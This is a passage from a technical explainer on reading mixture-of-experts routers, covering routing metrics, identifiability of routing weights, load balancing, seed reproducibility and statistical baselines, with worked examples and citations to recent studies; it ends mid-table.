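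A pooled model and separate models for each group can both be poor choices. *Group Probability-Weighted Tree Sums for Interpretable Modeling of Heterogeneous Data* (2022) simulates four groups centred at 0, 2, 4 and 6 on a feature X₁. In the groups at 0 and 2, the outcome is positive when a second feature, X₂, exceeds 0. In the groups at 4 and 6, it is positive when X₂ exceeds 2. Four separate models would learn each rule twice, each time from half the data that follows it. A pooled decision tree may miss the border between the rules at X₁ = 3, because splitting there does little by itself to predict the outcome. Similarity of inputs doesn't show which groups share a rule either, because the group at 2 is as close to the group at 4, which has a different rule, as it is to the group at 0, which has the same one.

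For investors, a finer category than the sector may work better. In an experiment on equity options, Barreau and colleagues gave the gate the identities of about 160 investors and plotted their routing weights on a two-dimensional map. Investors from the same sector and region tended to appear in the same clusters, though Barreau and colleagues don't report how strong this tendency was. Some investors had noisy rows that fitted no clear group, and they had on average a sixth as much training data. Still, the pattern suggests that splitting sectors by region is one of the first things to try.

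### A speaker whose own expert went unused

A matrix that compares categories in pairs can miss a category whose rule combines the rules of several others. *The Meta-Pi Network* (Hampshire and Waibel, 1990) describes such a case in speech recognition. The system distinguished the consonants b, d and g in recordings of six Japanese announcers, two women and four men. Hampshire and Waibel first trained one expert on each announcer's speech, then trained a gate to combine the six experts' outputs. The gate received the speech but not the speaker's identity, and its training depended only on whether the combined output was correct.

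One of the men had an expert of his own, although retellings of this work often say he did not. The trained gate never used that expert for any speaker. Instead, the model recognised his consonants by blending the other men's experts, and got 99.8% of them right, which is roughly one error in about 600 test sounds.

Hampshire and Waibel explain that this man's expert was accurate on his own speech but poor on the other five-sixths of the training data. The gate showed that the other men's experts, in the right combination, could already handle his speech, so his own added nothing. A cross-test would have suggested a separate category for him, because his expert fails on the other speakers. A category may not need its own expert if a blend of the existing ones already predicts it well, so this is worth checking before adding one.

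The man did not necessarily speak like any of the others. A blend of three experts can produce a rule that none of them has alone, and the gate could change the blend from one sound to the next. The gate relied on a single expert for less than 30% of the recordings. For the rest, it used groups of experts that corresponded to broad types of voice, and it learned to separate men from women without gender labels.

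We can't tell from the whole system's accuracy whether the individual speaker or the type of voice is the better category. In Hampshire and Waibel's *Connectionist Architectures for Multi-Speaker Phoneme Recognition*, the system with a gate that used types of voice scored 98.4%, and a similar system with a gate trained to identify the speaker scored 98.3%, a difference of only a few sounds among several thousand. A single network trained on all six speakers scored 95.9%, so dividing the speech either way improved accuracy.

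### Tokens that do not follow their category

In a language model, a category can be right for some tokens of a text and wrong for others. In *MoE Routing Testbed*, Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) measured this in a setting they built so that they could say in advance how a good router should behave. They trained small language models on equal amounts of Wikipedia text in German, Korean, Japanese, Chinese, Hebrew, Thai, Hindi and Arabic. They chose languages with different scripts so that individual tokens would usually reveal the language. The models had a single layer with 32 experts, four of which ran on each token, so each of the eight languages could have four experts to itself.

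Digits, punctuation and names occur in many languages. To separate them from language-specific tokens, Falke and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the language of each token on its own, and it was right for 79% of tokens. They had to withhold the surrounding text because the classifier could have used it to identify the language of even a comma. Tokens that it classified correctly and with high confidence counted as language-specific, and the rest counted as generic.

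Falke and colleagues then built a reference router that restricts each language-specific token to the four experts for its language and allows generic tokens to use any of the 32. They could vary the proportion of restricted tokens from none to all by changing the confidence threshold.

Forcing every token to follow its language gave the worst predictions, behind even fully learned routing. Forcing only the tokens with the most confident classifications, about half of them, gave the best, and with this setting the reference router outperformed every learned router tested. Forcing all tokens probably does worse because eight sets of experts must learn the same digits and punctuation separately, each from an eighth of the data.

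Language is a useful category here, but only for about half of the tokens. The exact proportion depends on the classifier, so it isn't a property of the languages themselves. Japanese and Chinese, for instance, share many characters, and a classifier that sees only one token cannot always tell them apart. The reference router also has an advantage unrelated to language, because its assignment of many tokens is fixed from the start, while a learned router has to learn one during training. Giving the same tokens an arbitrary but fixed assignment would show how much of the improvement comes from having a fixed assignment.

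### Measuring how closely the routing follows the categories

To compare learned routers with the reference, Falke and colleagues define a measure called routing purity. Let nᵢ be the number of language-specific tokens that expert i receives, and nᵢ(d) the number of these that are in language d. With E experts,

purity = (1/E)·Σ [largest nᵢ(d) / nᵢ]

where the sum runs over the experts. An expert that receives 700 German, 200 Hindi and 100 Thai tokens contributes 0.7. Purity is 1 if every expert receives only one language, and with eight equally common languages it is about 0.125 if the routing ignores language. Generic tokens do not count, so experts can share punctuation without lowering the score.

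Purity gives every expert the same influence, however few tokens it receives. Suppose 28 of the 32 experts receive only German, and the other four receive the remaining seven languages in equal parts. The purity is then 0.89, although seven of the eight languages share the same experts. Falke and colleagues therefore report a second number, expert utilisation:

utilisation = Σ min(uᵢ, 1/E)

where uᵢ is the proportion of all selections that go to expert i. It equals 1 if all experts receive the same number of tokens. In the example with 28 German experts it is only 0.25, which exposes the problem.

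Experts can be specialised even when purity is low, because purity measures only how routing relates to the labels that the investigator supplies. If the labels are languages, a router that sent football articles in all languages to one set of experts and chemistry articles to another would have a purity close to the minimum. High purity is evidence that routing follows those labels, but it does not show whether the experts for German and the experts for Thai process their tokens differently.

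### How load balancing can hide a category

Purity also depends on how the developers balanced the load. Falke and colleagues trained 98 versions of the model, using four balancing methods at different strengths and scopes. The scope is the number of sequences over which the model has to use its experts evenly. Each sequence was 8,192 tokens in a single language, and each training batch contained 64 sequences.

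When the scope is one sequence, balancing works against the categories. A German sequence should go mostly to the four German experts, but the balancing pressure pushes its tokens towards all 32. Models could therefore have high purity or high utilisation but not both, and weakening the pressure raised purity and lowered utilisation in a nearly linear trade-off. With a larger scope, the German experts can process one sequence while the Thai experts process another. Models then achieved better combinations of purity and utilisation and predicted text better. The choice of balancing method made little difference compared with the scope.

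Falke and colleagues also tested a limit on how many tokens an expert may process at once, which some developers impose to keep their processors evenly loaded. Tokens above the limit skip the experts entirely. Stricter limits lowered the highest purity that any model reached. Under such limits, models with strong balancing over few sequences predicted best because they lost the fewest tokens.

Identical rows for two languages may therefore be a product of the training setup. Many public training programs balance the load over the text on one processor, which in large runs is often a single sequence. An investigator who finds that German and Thai share experts should check how much text the load was balanced over before concluding that the model treats the languages alike.

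To test whether the effect of scope holds for larger models, Falke and colleagues trained models with 9.6 billion parameters, 35 times as many as the small ones, on two trillion tokens of ordinary training text. They balanced the load over 4, 16 or 64 sequences. Utilisation was about 0.96 in every case, but the models with a larger scope predicted text better, especially scientific papers and mathematics. Falke and colleagues attribute this to greater specialisation, but the evidence for specialisation at this scale is indirect. They could not measure purity in these models because ordinary training text has no agreed division into categories.

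In small models, loss on ordinary text is a poor guide to how well the experts have divided the languages. Falke and colleagues trained 98 configurations on eight-language data and gave each a combined score for purity and utilisation. The scores had a rank correlation of −0.80 with the loss on that data, so models that did well on both measures usually predicted text better. When the same configurations were trained on ordinary text, the correlation between the original scores and the new loss was only −0.28.

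The results also varied between layers of the same model. Falke and colleagues trained eight-layer models with experts in every second layer. Purity was low in the first expert layer regardless of the balancing, but higher in the last than in any of the single-layer models. The same eight categories can therefore describe the routing well in one layer and badly in another, and an average over all layers would hide this.

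## When different routing weights describe the same behaviour

If only the gate receives the category, categories with equal routing weights follow the same decision rule, but categories with very different weights can too. Grouping categories by their weights can therefore split a real group in two. More data doesn't help, because the different weights produce the same model outputs.

### Experts that can replace one another

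Suppose that experts 1 and 2 in the electricity model have learned the same function f. The output is then

y(x) = g₁·f(x) + g₂·f(x) + g₃·f₃(x) = (g₁ + g₂)·f(x) + g₃·f₃(x)

so only the sum of the first two weights matters. If schools have the row (0.9, 0.1, 0) and offices have (0.1, 0.9, 0), the attribution table shows two categories with different main experts. But the model makes the same prediction for a school and an office with the same floor area, hour and temperature.

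Different routing weights can give the same output even when no two experts are identical. Suppose expert 3 always predicts the average of experts 1 and 2. The rows (0.45, 0.55, 0) and (0, 0.1, 0.9) then both produce 0.45·f₁ + 0.55·f₂, although the weights make expert 3 seem unused in the first row and dominant in the second.

In general, the experts are linearly dependent if some numbers v₁ to vₙ, not all zero, satisfy v₁·f₁(x) + … + vₙ·fₙ(x) = 0 for every input x. Adding a multiple of v to a row then leaves the output unchanged. Routing weights must still sum to one, so a row can change in this way only if the numbers in v sum to zero, as they do in this example, where v = (1, 1, −2).

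Chance partly determines which of the possible rows of routing weights training produces. An entropy penalty pushes each category towards a single expert, but it is equally low for either of two identical experts. Ten categories that share one rule could therefore be split into two sharp groups. The specialisation loss of Barreau and colleagues discourages duplicate experts, but *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* (2026) points out that load balancing does not.

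### When the output determines the weights

A model's weights are identifiable if no other weights would produce the same outputs. For a gate that receives only the category, each row of routing weights is identifiable if the experts are linearly independent. If rows p and q give the same output for every x, then (p₁ − q₁)·f₁(x) + … + (pₙ − qₙ)·fₙ(x) = 0. Because the experts are linearly independent, every difference must be zero, so the rows are the same.

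Identifying the routing weights requires stronger conditions when the gate also receives x, because changes in the experts can compensate for changes in the gate. In a model with two experts, we could set both weights to 0.5 and multiply each expert's output by twice its old weight without changing the model's output. An identifiability theorem therefore has to restrict the functions that the experts can compute.

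Nguyen, Ho and Rinaldo (2024) show in *On Least Square Estimation in Softmax Gating Mixture of Experts* that, for softmax gates with linear scores, two models that agree on almost every input have the same experts and the same gate, apart from the order of the experts. The experts must come from a family in which different parameters give linearly independent functions. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the softmax weights unchanged, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the same weights as 7, 6 and 5. The proof therefore fixes the last expert's gate parameters at zero. Without this convention, the gate's parameters are identifiable only up to a common shift.

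Bariletto, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On Bayesian Softmax-Gated Mixture-of-Experts Models*, prove a version of the result with the shift for models that predict a probability distribution instead of a single number. They require distinct experts and distinct differences between the experts' gate parameters. A distribution contains more information than its average. For example, an even blend of bell curves centred at 10 and 90 kW has the same average as one curve centred at 50 kW, but a different shape.

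Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, prove similar results for experts that are neural networks with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. If every expert runs on every input, it is enough that the experts are all different and that no two pairs of experts have the same difference between their gate vectors. For top-k routing with k above 1, the conditions are stricter:

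- Two experts may not agree throughout any region of the input space, however small.
- The differences between successive experts' gate vectors must be linearly independent.

Even then, the theorem identifies an expert only on inputs the router sends to it. It does not cover k = 1, where multiplying all the scores by a positive constant does not change the model's output.

Large networks may violate several of these conditions. Two different ReLU networks can agree on a whole region of inputs, for instance where both output zero. The gate-vector differences cannot be linearly independent if the number of experts exceeds the dimension of the hidden state by more than one. K3's router passes each score through a sigmoid, so the softmax theorems do not apply to it.

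Linear independence of the experts is harder to check. In *Experts Exhibit Structured Redundancy*, Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026) took two language models, DeepSeek-V2-Lite (64 experts per layer) and Qwen3-30B-A3B (128), and ran every expert on the same sample of text. They then calculated the effective rank of the experts' mean outputs, which equals the number of experts if the mean outputs are perpendicular and equally long. In every layer, the effective rank was at most about 65% of that number.

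This does not prove that the experts are linearly dependent. Two experts whose mean outputs have a cosine similarity of 0.8 are linearly independent, yet their effective rank is only 1.38, or 69% of the maximum. The mean also leaves out how an expert's output varies from token to token. But even near-dependence is a problem, because large changes in the weights then have little effect on the output.

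Redundancy also depends on how developers create the experts. In *FineRMoE* (2026), experts that began as copies of one pretrained network were the most similar of the four designs compared. Such experts are identical when first copied, so routing has no effect at that point. *SlimMoE* (2025) compares a random pair of experts from Mixtral with a random pair from Phi-3.5-MoE and finds the Mixtral pair much more similar. The most similar neurons in the Mixtral pair also tend to occupy the same positions in both experts, which would fit a common starting point.

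Even identifiable parameters can be hard to estimate. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the estimates converge extremely slowly when the gate and linear experts both receive the input x. In their simulations, ten times as much data reduced the parameter error by only about 13% with linear experts, compared with about 71% with sigmoid experts, although the two error measures differ slightly.

### Measuring differences in output

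For a gate that receives only the category, we can correct the routing distance for redundant experts. Let dᵢ be the weight of expert i for category a minus its weight for category b. For the same features x, the model's outputs for the two categories differ by

y_a(x) − y_b(x) = d₁·f₁(x) + … + dₙ·fₙ(x)

Squaring this and averaging over the inputs gives

D(a, b) = Σᵢ Σⱼ dᵢ·dⱼ·Gᵢⱼ = dᵀGd

where Gᵢⱼ is the average of fᵢ(x)·fⱼ(x). To compute G, we run all the experts on the same held-out inputs. If the experts output vectors, the dot product replaces the ordinary product.

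Let category a be schools, with the row (0.9, 0.1, 0), category b offices, with (0.1, 0.9, 0), and category c hospitals, with (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). Experts 1 and 2 are identical, and expert 3 is uncorrelated with them, so its average product with each is zero. Every expert has unit power, which means its average squared output is 1. The last column of the table gives the results when experts 1 and 2 are only similar, with an average product of 0.9.

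| Pair | Difference d | Squared routing distance | Output difference D | D if experts 1 and 2 are only similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | (0.8, −0.8, 0) | 1.28 | 0 | 0.128 |
| a and c | (0.8, 0, −0.8) | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| b and c | (0, 0.8, −0.8) | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.28 |

By routing distance, the three categories are equally far apart. By output difference, schools and offices share a rule and hospitals have another.

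The correction can also increase a distance. If expert 3's outputs were ten times larger, moving a weight of 0.1 from expert 1 to expert 3 would give a squared distance of 0.02 between the routing weights but 1.01 between the outputs. It is therefore not always safe to merge nearly identical rows.

D includes differences in level. If two experts predict the same daily pattern but one is always 20 kW higher, D will be positive for categories that use different experts. Subtracting each expert's mean output before computing G removes the difference in level and leaves only the difference in how the predictions respond to x.

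The formula assumes that a category has the same weights for every input, which is false for the routers in language models. Suppose half the tokens in both legal texts and news articles are names. The router sends names to expert 1 and other tokens to expert 2 in legal texts, and does the reverse in news articles. Both categories have average weights of (0.5, 0.5), so the formula gives zero, although the same token would go to different experts in the two kinds of text.

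Top-k cut-offs cause a different problem. If the gate receives only the category, the formula still works with the weights that remain after the cut-off. But G includes experts' outputs on kinds of input they never received in training, where their behaviour is arbitrary. Two experts might agree wherever the model uses them and differ elsewhere, which would make D too large.

The result also depends on which inputs we average over. Hospitals are usually larger than schools, so averaging over all buildings partly compares their rules on hospital-sized schools. If experts 1 and 2 agree on small buildings and diverge on large ones, schools and offices can share a rule in practice but not over the whole range of sizes, so it helps to compute G separately on each category's own inputs. The formula no longer applies if the experts also receive the category, or if the model mixes their parameters,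 as in the chess model of Omi and colleagues.

### Different routings with similar performance

Two models with different outputs can still predict equally well on average. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, tested how much the routing design affects average prediction quality. They trained language models on Wikipedia text, each with about 80 million parameters and 1,024 tiny experts in each of eight layers. The basic router compresses the hidden state to 64 numbers and selects the experts whose learned vectors are closest to it in direction.

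Five designs used variations of this router. In one, each token went to 12 experts at once. In another, each token made three passes through four experts each, and the router chose again after every pass. Ternovtsii and Bilak trained each design with three random seeds, which set random choices such as the model's starting values. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, where lower is better. All 15 runs scored between 33.93 and 34.72, and every pair of designs was statistically equivalent to within one point.

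They also froze a router at its random starting values and trained only the rest of the model. This model reached 35.03 with a single seed, about 0.8 points worse than the average of the learned 12-expert design. But Mohamud, Wagner and Ravanelli (2026) report in *Self-Routing* that random routing did substantially worse than learned routing in a language model with eight experts per layer.

| Routing | Perplexity in Ternovtsii and Bilak | Perplexity in Mohamud and colleagues |
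|---|---|---|
| Learned linear router | 32.76 | 26.7 |
| Learned router with compressed hidden state | 33.93–34.72 | – |
| Eight numbers of the hidden state used directly as scores | – | 27.4 |
| Frozen random router | 35.03 | 27.0 |
| Fixed assignment by position | 36.04 | – |
| New random scores at every pass | – | 34.6 |

The columns come from different models, so scores can only be compared within a column. The two studies use "random" to mean different things, so their results don't contradict each other. The random baseline that did badly in *Self-Routing* drew new scores every time the model processed a text, so the same token in the same context could go to different experts. It did slightly worse than a model with no experts, which scored 33.6. In the same study, a frozen random router did almost as well as a learned one. Consistent routing seems to matter more than learned routing,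 as in the earlier experiments with random task assignments.

A frozen random router, like the learned routers that Wang and colleagues studied, gives similar hidden states similar scores, so its grouping is not arbitrary. The rest of the model can learn to arrange its hidden states to suit the router. Mohamud and colleagues found signs of this when they used part of the hidden state directly as scores. The numbers used for routing separated tokens by expert more clearly than other numbers from the same hidden state.

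*Routing Absorption in Sparse Attention* (2026) tests this kind of adaptation in attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, rather than in expert layers. With the attention weights frozen, perplexity was 10.71 with learned gates and 42.26 with random gates. As more layers became trainable, perplexity fell to about 17 with random gates and stayed near 10 with learned ones. In *Towards an empirical understanding of MoE design choices* (2024), a frozen router and a learned one distributed topics over the experts similarly, so a plausible attribution table doesn't prove that the router itself learned anything.

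There is also reason to be cautious about the small differences between Ternovtsii and Bilak's designs. An ordinary layer with only 12 neurons, as many as each token uses in their models, had a perplexity of 34.49. Choosing 12 tiny experts from 1,024 was therefore hardly better than using the same 12 neurons for every token, so a better grouping had little room to improve the result. The models still relied on their experts, since removing them from one trained model raised its perplexity from 33.9 to 494.5.

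Better routing can matter elsewhere. In their own study, the learned linear router beat all five designs, although most of its lead disappeared when they gave the compressed router the same number of parameters. Better routing also improved predictions in Falke and colleagues' eight-language models.

### What equal loss implies

When models with different groupings reach the same loss, no particular grouping is needed to reach it. The models may still compute different functions, because they can make their mistakes on different inputs. Equal loss is therefore not enough to apply the identifiability theorems. Ternovtsii and Bilak tested three of their designs on multiple-choice questions and could confirm equivalence in only one of nine comparisons. The design with the best perplexity did worst on two of the three tests, although all scores were close to chance.

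Equal loss also doesn't mean that the models divide the work in the same way. Smithline and Mascioli (2026), in *Sparsity Moves Computation*, trained small one-layer models to add 7 to three-digit numbers. Each digit of the answer requires adding 7, adding a carried 1, or copying the digit unchanged, so the task has natural categories. Models with four experts reached 100% accuracy in all five runs with learned routing, and also with frozen random routing. A model with one ordinary network in place of the experts also reached 100%.

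When Smithline and Mascioli switched off this part of each model, accuracy fell to 12% in the ordinary model, but only to 44% with learned routing and 49% with random routing. In the models with experts, much of the computation had moved into the attention layer. An attribution table for these models would describe only part of how they add, however clear it looked.

Accuracy can also be too noisy to compare groupings. *Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes a change that made the routing 2.23 times as even, measured by entropy, and sent different emotions to different experts. The change brought no detectable gain in accuracy, but the original model's accuracy ranged from 58% to 72% over six seeds, so a real improvement of a few points could easily have gone unnoticed.

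Finally, the grouping still matters within a given model, even when models with different groupings reach equal loss. Once the experts have adapted to their inputs, sending those inputs to other experts can hurt performance.

### Comparing groupings across seeds

To find out which parts of a grouping are reproducible, we can train the model again with different seeds. Expert numbers are arbitrary, so the comparison should be between pairs of categories, as in this hypothetical example:

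| Category | Weights in run 1 | Weights in run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Schools | (0.9, 0.1, 0) | (0, 0.1, 0.9) |
| Offices | (0.8, 0.2, 0) | (0.1, 0, 0.9) |
| Hospitals | (0, 0.1, 0.9) | (0.9, 0.1, 0) |

The tables from the two runs differ greatly cell by cell, but the grouping is exactly the same. In both runs, the squared distance is 0.02 between schools and offices, 1.62 between schools and hospitals, and 1.46 between offices and hospitals.

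The full procedure has four steps:

1. Train the model several times on the same data with the same settings, changing only the seed. Set aside any run with a clearly higher loss.
2. In each run, calculate the distance between every pair of categories. Use the output difference D where the formula applies and the distance between rows elsewhere.
3. Count how often each pair ends up close together, or correlate the lists of distances from different runs.
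4. Shuffle the category labels separately in each run and repeat the third step, to see how much agreement arises by chance.

The last step matters most when there are many categories. If the 308 investors in the Telefónica data were split at random into three equal groups in each of five runs, a given pair would have a 0.4% chance of sharing a group every time. With 47,278 pairs, about 195 would do so by chance.

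Another method is to match the experts of one run with those of another. *PRISM* (2026) does this for a vision model that learns from several other models, its teachers. It uses the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total agreement. Each teacher was associated mainly with similar groups of experts in every run, though the experts were less sharply divided in the deepest layer. Because the algorithm maximises agreement, it finds some even between unrelated tables, so this method also needs a comparison with shuffled labels. One-to-one matching also fails if one expert in one run corresponds to two duplicates in another.

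Matching by the experts' parameters is riskier. It worked well for Tran and colleagues, but they trained only the expert layers with different seeds and kept the rest of the model the same. Ternovtsii and Bilak compared two completely separate runs and found that the experts' weights matched no better than random vectors. This mismatch is weak evidence that the experts do different things, because separately trained models can represent the same information in different coordinates.

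Ternovtsii and Bilak therefore also compared the 20 words that each expert's output favours most. In the 12-expert design, each expert shared about five of these words on average with its best match in the other run, an overlap of 0.15 (shared words divided by all the distinct words on the two lists). They put this at roughly 500 times the level expected by chance. But their chance level is the expected overlap of one random pair of lists, while each expert's score is the best of 1,024 comparisons. The best of 1,024 random lists would overlap by about 0.03, so the similarity is real but only about five times the chance level.

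Some pairs of categories will share experts in one run but not in another. If the gate receives only the category, D helps to interpret these pairs. If D is small in every run, the two categories follow nearly the same rule, and only the choice between interchangeable experts varies. If D changes from run to run while the loss stays the same, the training data do not determine whether the categories share a rule, and the investigator should leave them ungrouped.

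## Building a table of categories and experts from a trained model

Most people who want to read a router start from a finished language model they lack the resources to retrain. Its router has no row for "French" or "legal text", so they have to build the rows by running labelled texts through the model, recording which experts the router sends them to and averaging the results. Several choices in this process affect the table.

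### Recording the routing

Raman, Bajamal and Rawassizadeh (2026) describe a typical set-up in *MoEXViz*. They attach a small function, called a hook, to each router to copy its output whenever the model runs. For every token and layer, they save the selected experts, the routing weights of those experts, and the softmax distribution over all experts before the top-k cut-off.

The texts should differ in category but otherwise be as alike as possible, including in format. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked in six language models for the neurons inside the experts that contribute most to the output, taking the routing weights into account. Two samples with the same subject and format shared 61% to 67% of these neurons on average. Samples with the same subject but different formats (multiple-choice questions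 and longer answers) shared only 35%. Comparing medical exam questions with legal essays would therefore partly measure the difference in format.

We can record the routing while the model reads a given text or while it writes its own. A given text has a known label and stays the same for every model. Generated text is closer to how people use the model, but it varies from run to run and can drift out of its category. The model can also route the two kinds of text differently, so separate tables are better.

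Each layer needs its own table, because expert 5 in one layer is unrelated to expert 5 in the next. To summarise several layers, we can average the distances between categories, but not the rows themselves. The choice of layer can make a large difference. Gopinath, Raghul and Thenmozhi (2026), in *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, trained a small English–German model with eight experts in each of four layers. They sorted words into three linguistic categories, including irregular forms and words that link clauses. The mutual information between category and routing, which is zero if every category has the same row, was 0.052, 0.038, 0.115 and 0.021 in the four layers. If we report only the highest value, we should pick the layer using one half of the texts and measure it on the other half.

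The next choice is how to average. If one legal document has 9,000 tokens and nine others have 1,000 each, an average over tokens gives the long document half of the influence. Averaging within each document first reduces this to a tenth. Averaging over tokens suits questions about the experts' workload, while averaging within documents first suits questions about legal documents in general. Some investigators record the gating output only for the last token, whose hidden state can draw on the whole text, but that output may reflect how the text ends more than its subject.

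The cells can contain average weights or selection frequencies. Suppose the router selects expert 1 for every token with a weight of 0.1, and expert 2 for a fifth of the tokens with a weight of 0.5. Both have an average weight of 0.1, but their selection frequencies are 100% and 20%. Average weights reflect an expert's influence better because the weights scale its output. Selection frequencies show how often each expert runs, and *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) uses such counts to make the most responsible experts easier to pick out. However, they treat a barely selected expert the same as the one with the highest weight. According to *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (2026), the average weight in three models for images and text fell gradually from the first selected expert to the last.

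The full softmax distribution also includes experts that narrowly missed selection. A table built from it keeps more information about how the router scored the experts, but it counts experts that had no effect on the output. For models such as K3, where a correction affects the selection but not the weights, both kinds of table are worth making.

### Comparing two rows

Let p and q be the rows of two categories, each adding up to one. Four measures of similarity are common.

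Cosine similarity compares the directions of the rows. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have no expert in common:

cos(p, q) = Σ pᵢ·qᵢ / (√Σ pᵢ² · √Σ qᵢ²)

Total variation is the proportion of the routing that would have to move to other experts to turn one row into the other:

TV(p, q) = ½·Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Jensen–Shannon distance compares each row with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

JS(p, q) = √(½·KL(p‖m) + ½·KL(q‖m)), with KL(p‖m) = Σ pᵢ·ln(pᵢ/mᵢ)

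With natural logarithms, it runs from 0 to 0.83. It gives more importance than total variation to experts that one category hardly uses.

Jaccard overlap compares only the sets of most-used experts, A and B. It is the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them, |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|. The sets can have a fixed size, or contain the fewest experts that together carry a chosen share of the load, such as 80%.

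Here is a hypothetical table for a layer with four experts:

| Category | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Spanish | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Code | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The four measures give the following results:

| Pair | Cosine | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon | Overlap at 80% of the load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
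| French–Spanish | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 1 |
| French–code | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Spanish–code | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0 |

All four measures place French next to Spanish and far from code. The overlap does not show the small difference between French and Spanish, because experts 1 and 2 carry exactly 80% of the load in both. The overlap would still be 1 if the Spanish row were (0.30, 0.50, 0.10, 0.10), even though the total variation would then be 0.20.

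Jensen–Shannon distance and total variation can also disagree. The rows (0.95, 0.05) and (1, 0) have a total variation of 0.05, the same as French and Spanish, but their Jensen–Shannon distance is 0.13, about three times as large. Jensen–Shannon distance's sensitivity to small shares is useful if a rarely used expert matters, but it also makes the measure more sensitive to noise in small cells.

### How the choice of categories moves the score

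A single number summarizing the whole table depends on how the investigator defines the categories. One such number is purity, which Falke and colleagues used for their eight languages. With equal numbers of French, Spanish and code tokens, expert 1 receives 0.50 parts French out of 1.05, a proportion of 0.48. The proportions for the other experts are 0.47, 0.67 and 0.67. The purity is the average of all four, 0.57.

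Merging French and Spanish raises the purity to 0.78 without any change to the model. The chance level also rises, from 0.33 to 0.67, because two-thirds of the tokens now have the same label. If we then halve the French and Spanish samples so that the merged category is as large as code, purity is 0.80 and the chance level is 0.50.

| Categories | Purity | Chance level | Mutual information | Proportion of category entropy |
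|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, Spanish, code | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| French and Spanish merged, code | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| The same, with equal numbers of tokens | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.28 |

Mutual information is steadier. It is the average of KL(row‖overall row) over the categories, weighted by token count. Merging two nearly identical rows barely changes it, and its chance level is close to zero in large samples. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) divides it by the entropy of the categories, so that 1 means the routing identifies the category perfectly. This makes the result easier to interpret but partly restores the sensitivity to merging, which raises the normalized value from 0.16 to 0.27.

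### Shuffled labels and untrained routers

Falke and colleagues note that there is no ground truth for how a router should assign tokens. An investigator therefore can't mark a table as right or wrong, but can compare it with tables that would arise if category and routing were unrelated.

The simplest way to test whether the table's pattern could be due to chance is to repeatedly shuffle the category labels, rebuild the table and measure it again. Gopinath and colleagues did this 1,000 times, shuffling labels between whole sentences. In the third of their four expert layers, the mutual information was 0.1148 with the real labels and averaged 0.0003 with shuffled ones, and no shuffled table came close to the real value.

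Scoring higher than shuffled labels is easy, however, because with 12,000 test sentences even a tiny difference between categories stands out from chance. It also doesn't mean that the router learned the distinction, since a frozen, untrained router scored 0.0274, about a quarter of the trained router's value.

Neither comparison shows what would happen in another training run. Gopinath and colleagues also trained a second kind of model on a mixture of English and German from the start, using two seeds. In the first run, mutual information in the same layer was 0.65 for English and 0.11 for German. In the second, it was 0.08 for English and 0.21 for German. Someone with only the first model could have concluded, with strong statistical support, that English words produce more specialised routing.

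### Resampling whole documents

Tokens from the same document are not independent observations. Mixtral is a language model with eight experts per layer. In a middle layer, consecutive tokens had the same first-choice expert 24% to 28% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random assignment (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024, *Mixtral of Experts*). A million tokens from five documents therefore contain much less information about a category than a million tokens from a thousand documents.

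We can estimate the uncertainty by drawing documents at random with replacement, as many as in the original sample, rebuilding the table, and repeating this perhaps a thousand times. Suppose that expert 1's share varies between documents of the same language with a standard deviation of 0.10. With five French and five Spanish documents, the difference between the two languages has a standard error of 0.063, however long the documents are. The difference of 0.05 in the worked table would then be too small to distinguish from sampling noise. With 100 documents per language, the standard error is 0.014, so the same difference would be more than three standard errors.

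Distances between rows need a further check because they can't be negative, so noise makes them positive even when the model routes two categories the same way. Two random halves of the French documents will have slightly different rows, and the distance between those rows is the right baseline for judging the distance between French and Spanish.

Raman and colleagues compared biomedical and legal prompts, only five of each, in OLMoE, an open language model with 64 experts per layer, of which eight are active. In the last layer, six of the eight most-used experts differed between the two subjects. Two random sets of eight would differ in seven on average, so the sets for the two subjects look almost unrelated. They do not treat the finding as statistically established.

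### Experts that every category uses

An expert that runs on almost everything makes all categories look more alike. Suppose we halve every entry in the worked table and add a fifth expert that takes the other half of the weight in each category. The cosine similarity between French and code rises from 0.46 to 0.86, and the total variation distance falls from 0.60 to 0.30. Removing the fifth expert and rescaling each row to sum to one restores the original values.

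Removing shared experts requires a cut-off for what counts as shared, but subtraction does not. Zhou and colleagues take an expert's share of the selections in one category and subtract its average share in the others, so a shared expert ends up near zero. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* instead subtracts how often the expert is selected in a baseline collection of text. Most experts were then close to zero, and a few had large positive values. The result depends on the comparison, though, so French experts stand out less against Spanish than against code.

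Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Specialization* that shared experts dominate the routing of language models. They tested three models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 57 subjects, which they grouped into nine domains such as mathematics, the humanities, and law and business. They recorded the routing weights at the last token of each question, then averaged them by domain.

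An expert became a candidate if it ranked among the top k in at least eight of the nine domains, where k is the number of experts the model runs per token. A candidate joined the "standing committee" if no other candidate beat it on both average rank and consistency of rank.

| Model | Experts used per token | Committee size | Share of routing weight, lowest to highest layer |
|---|---|---|---|
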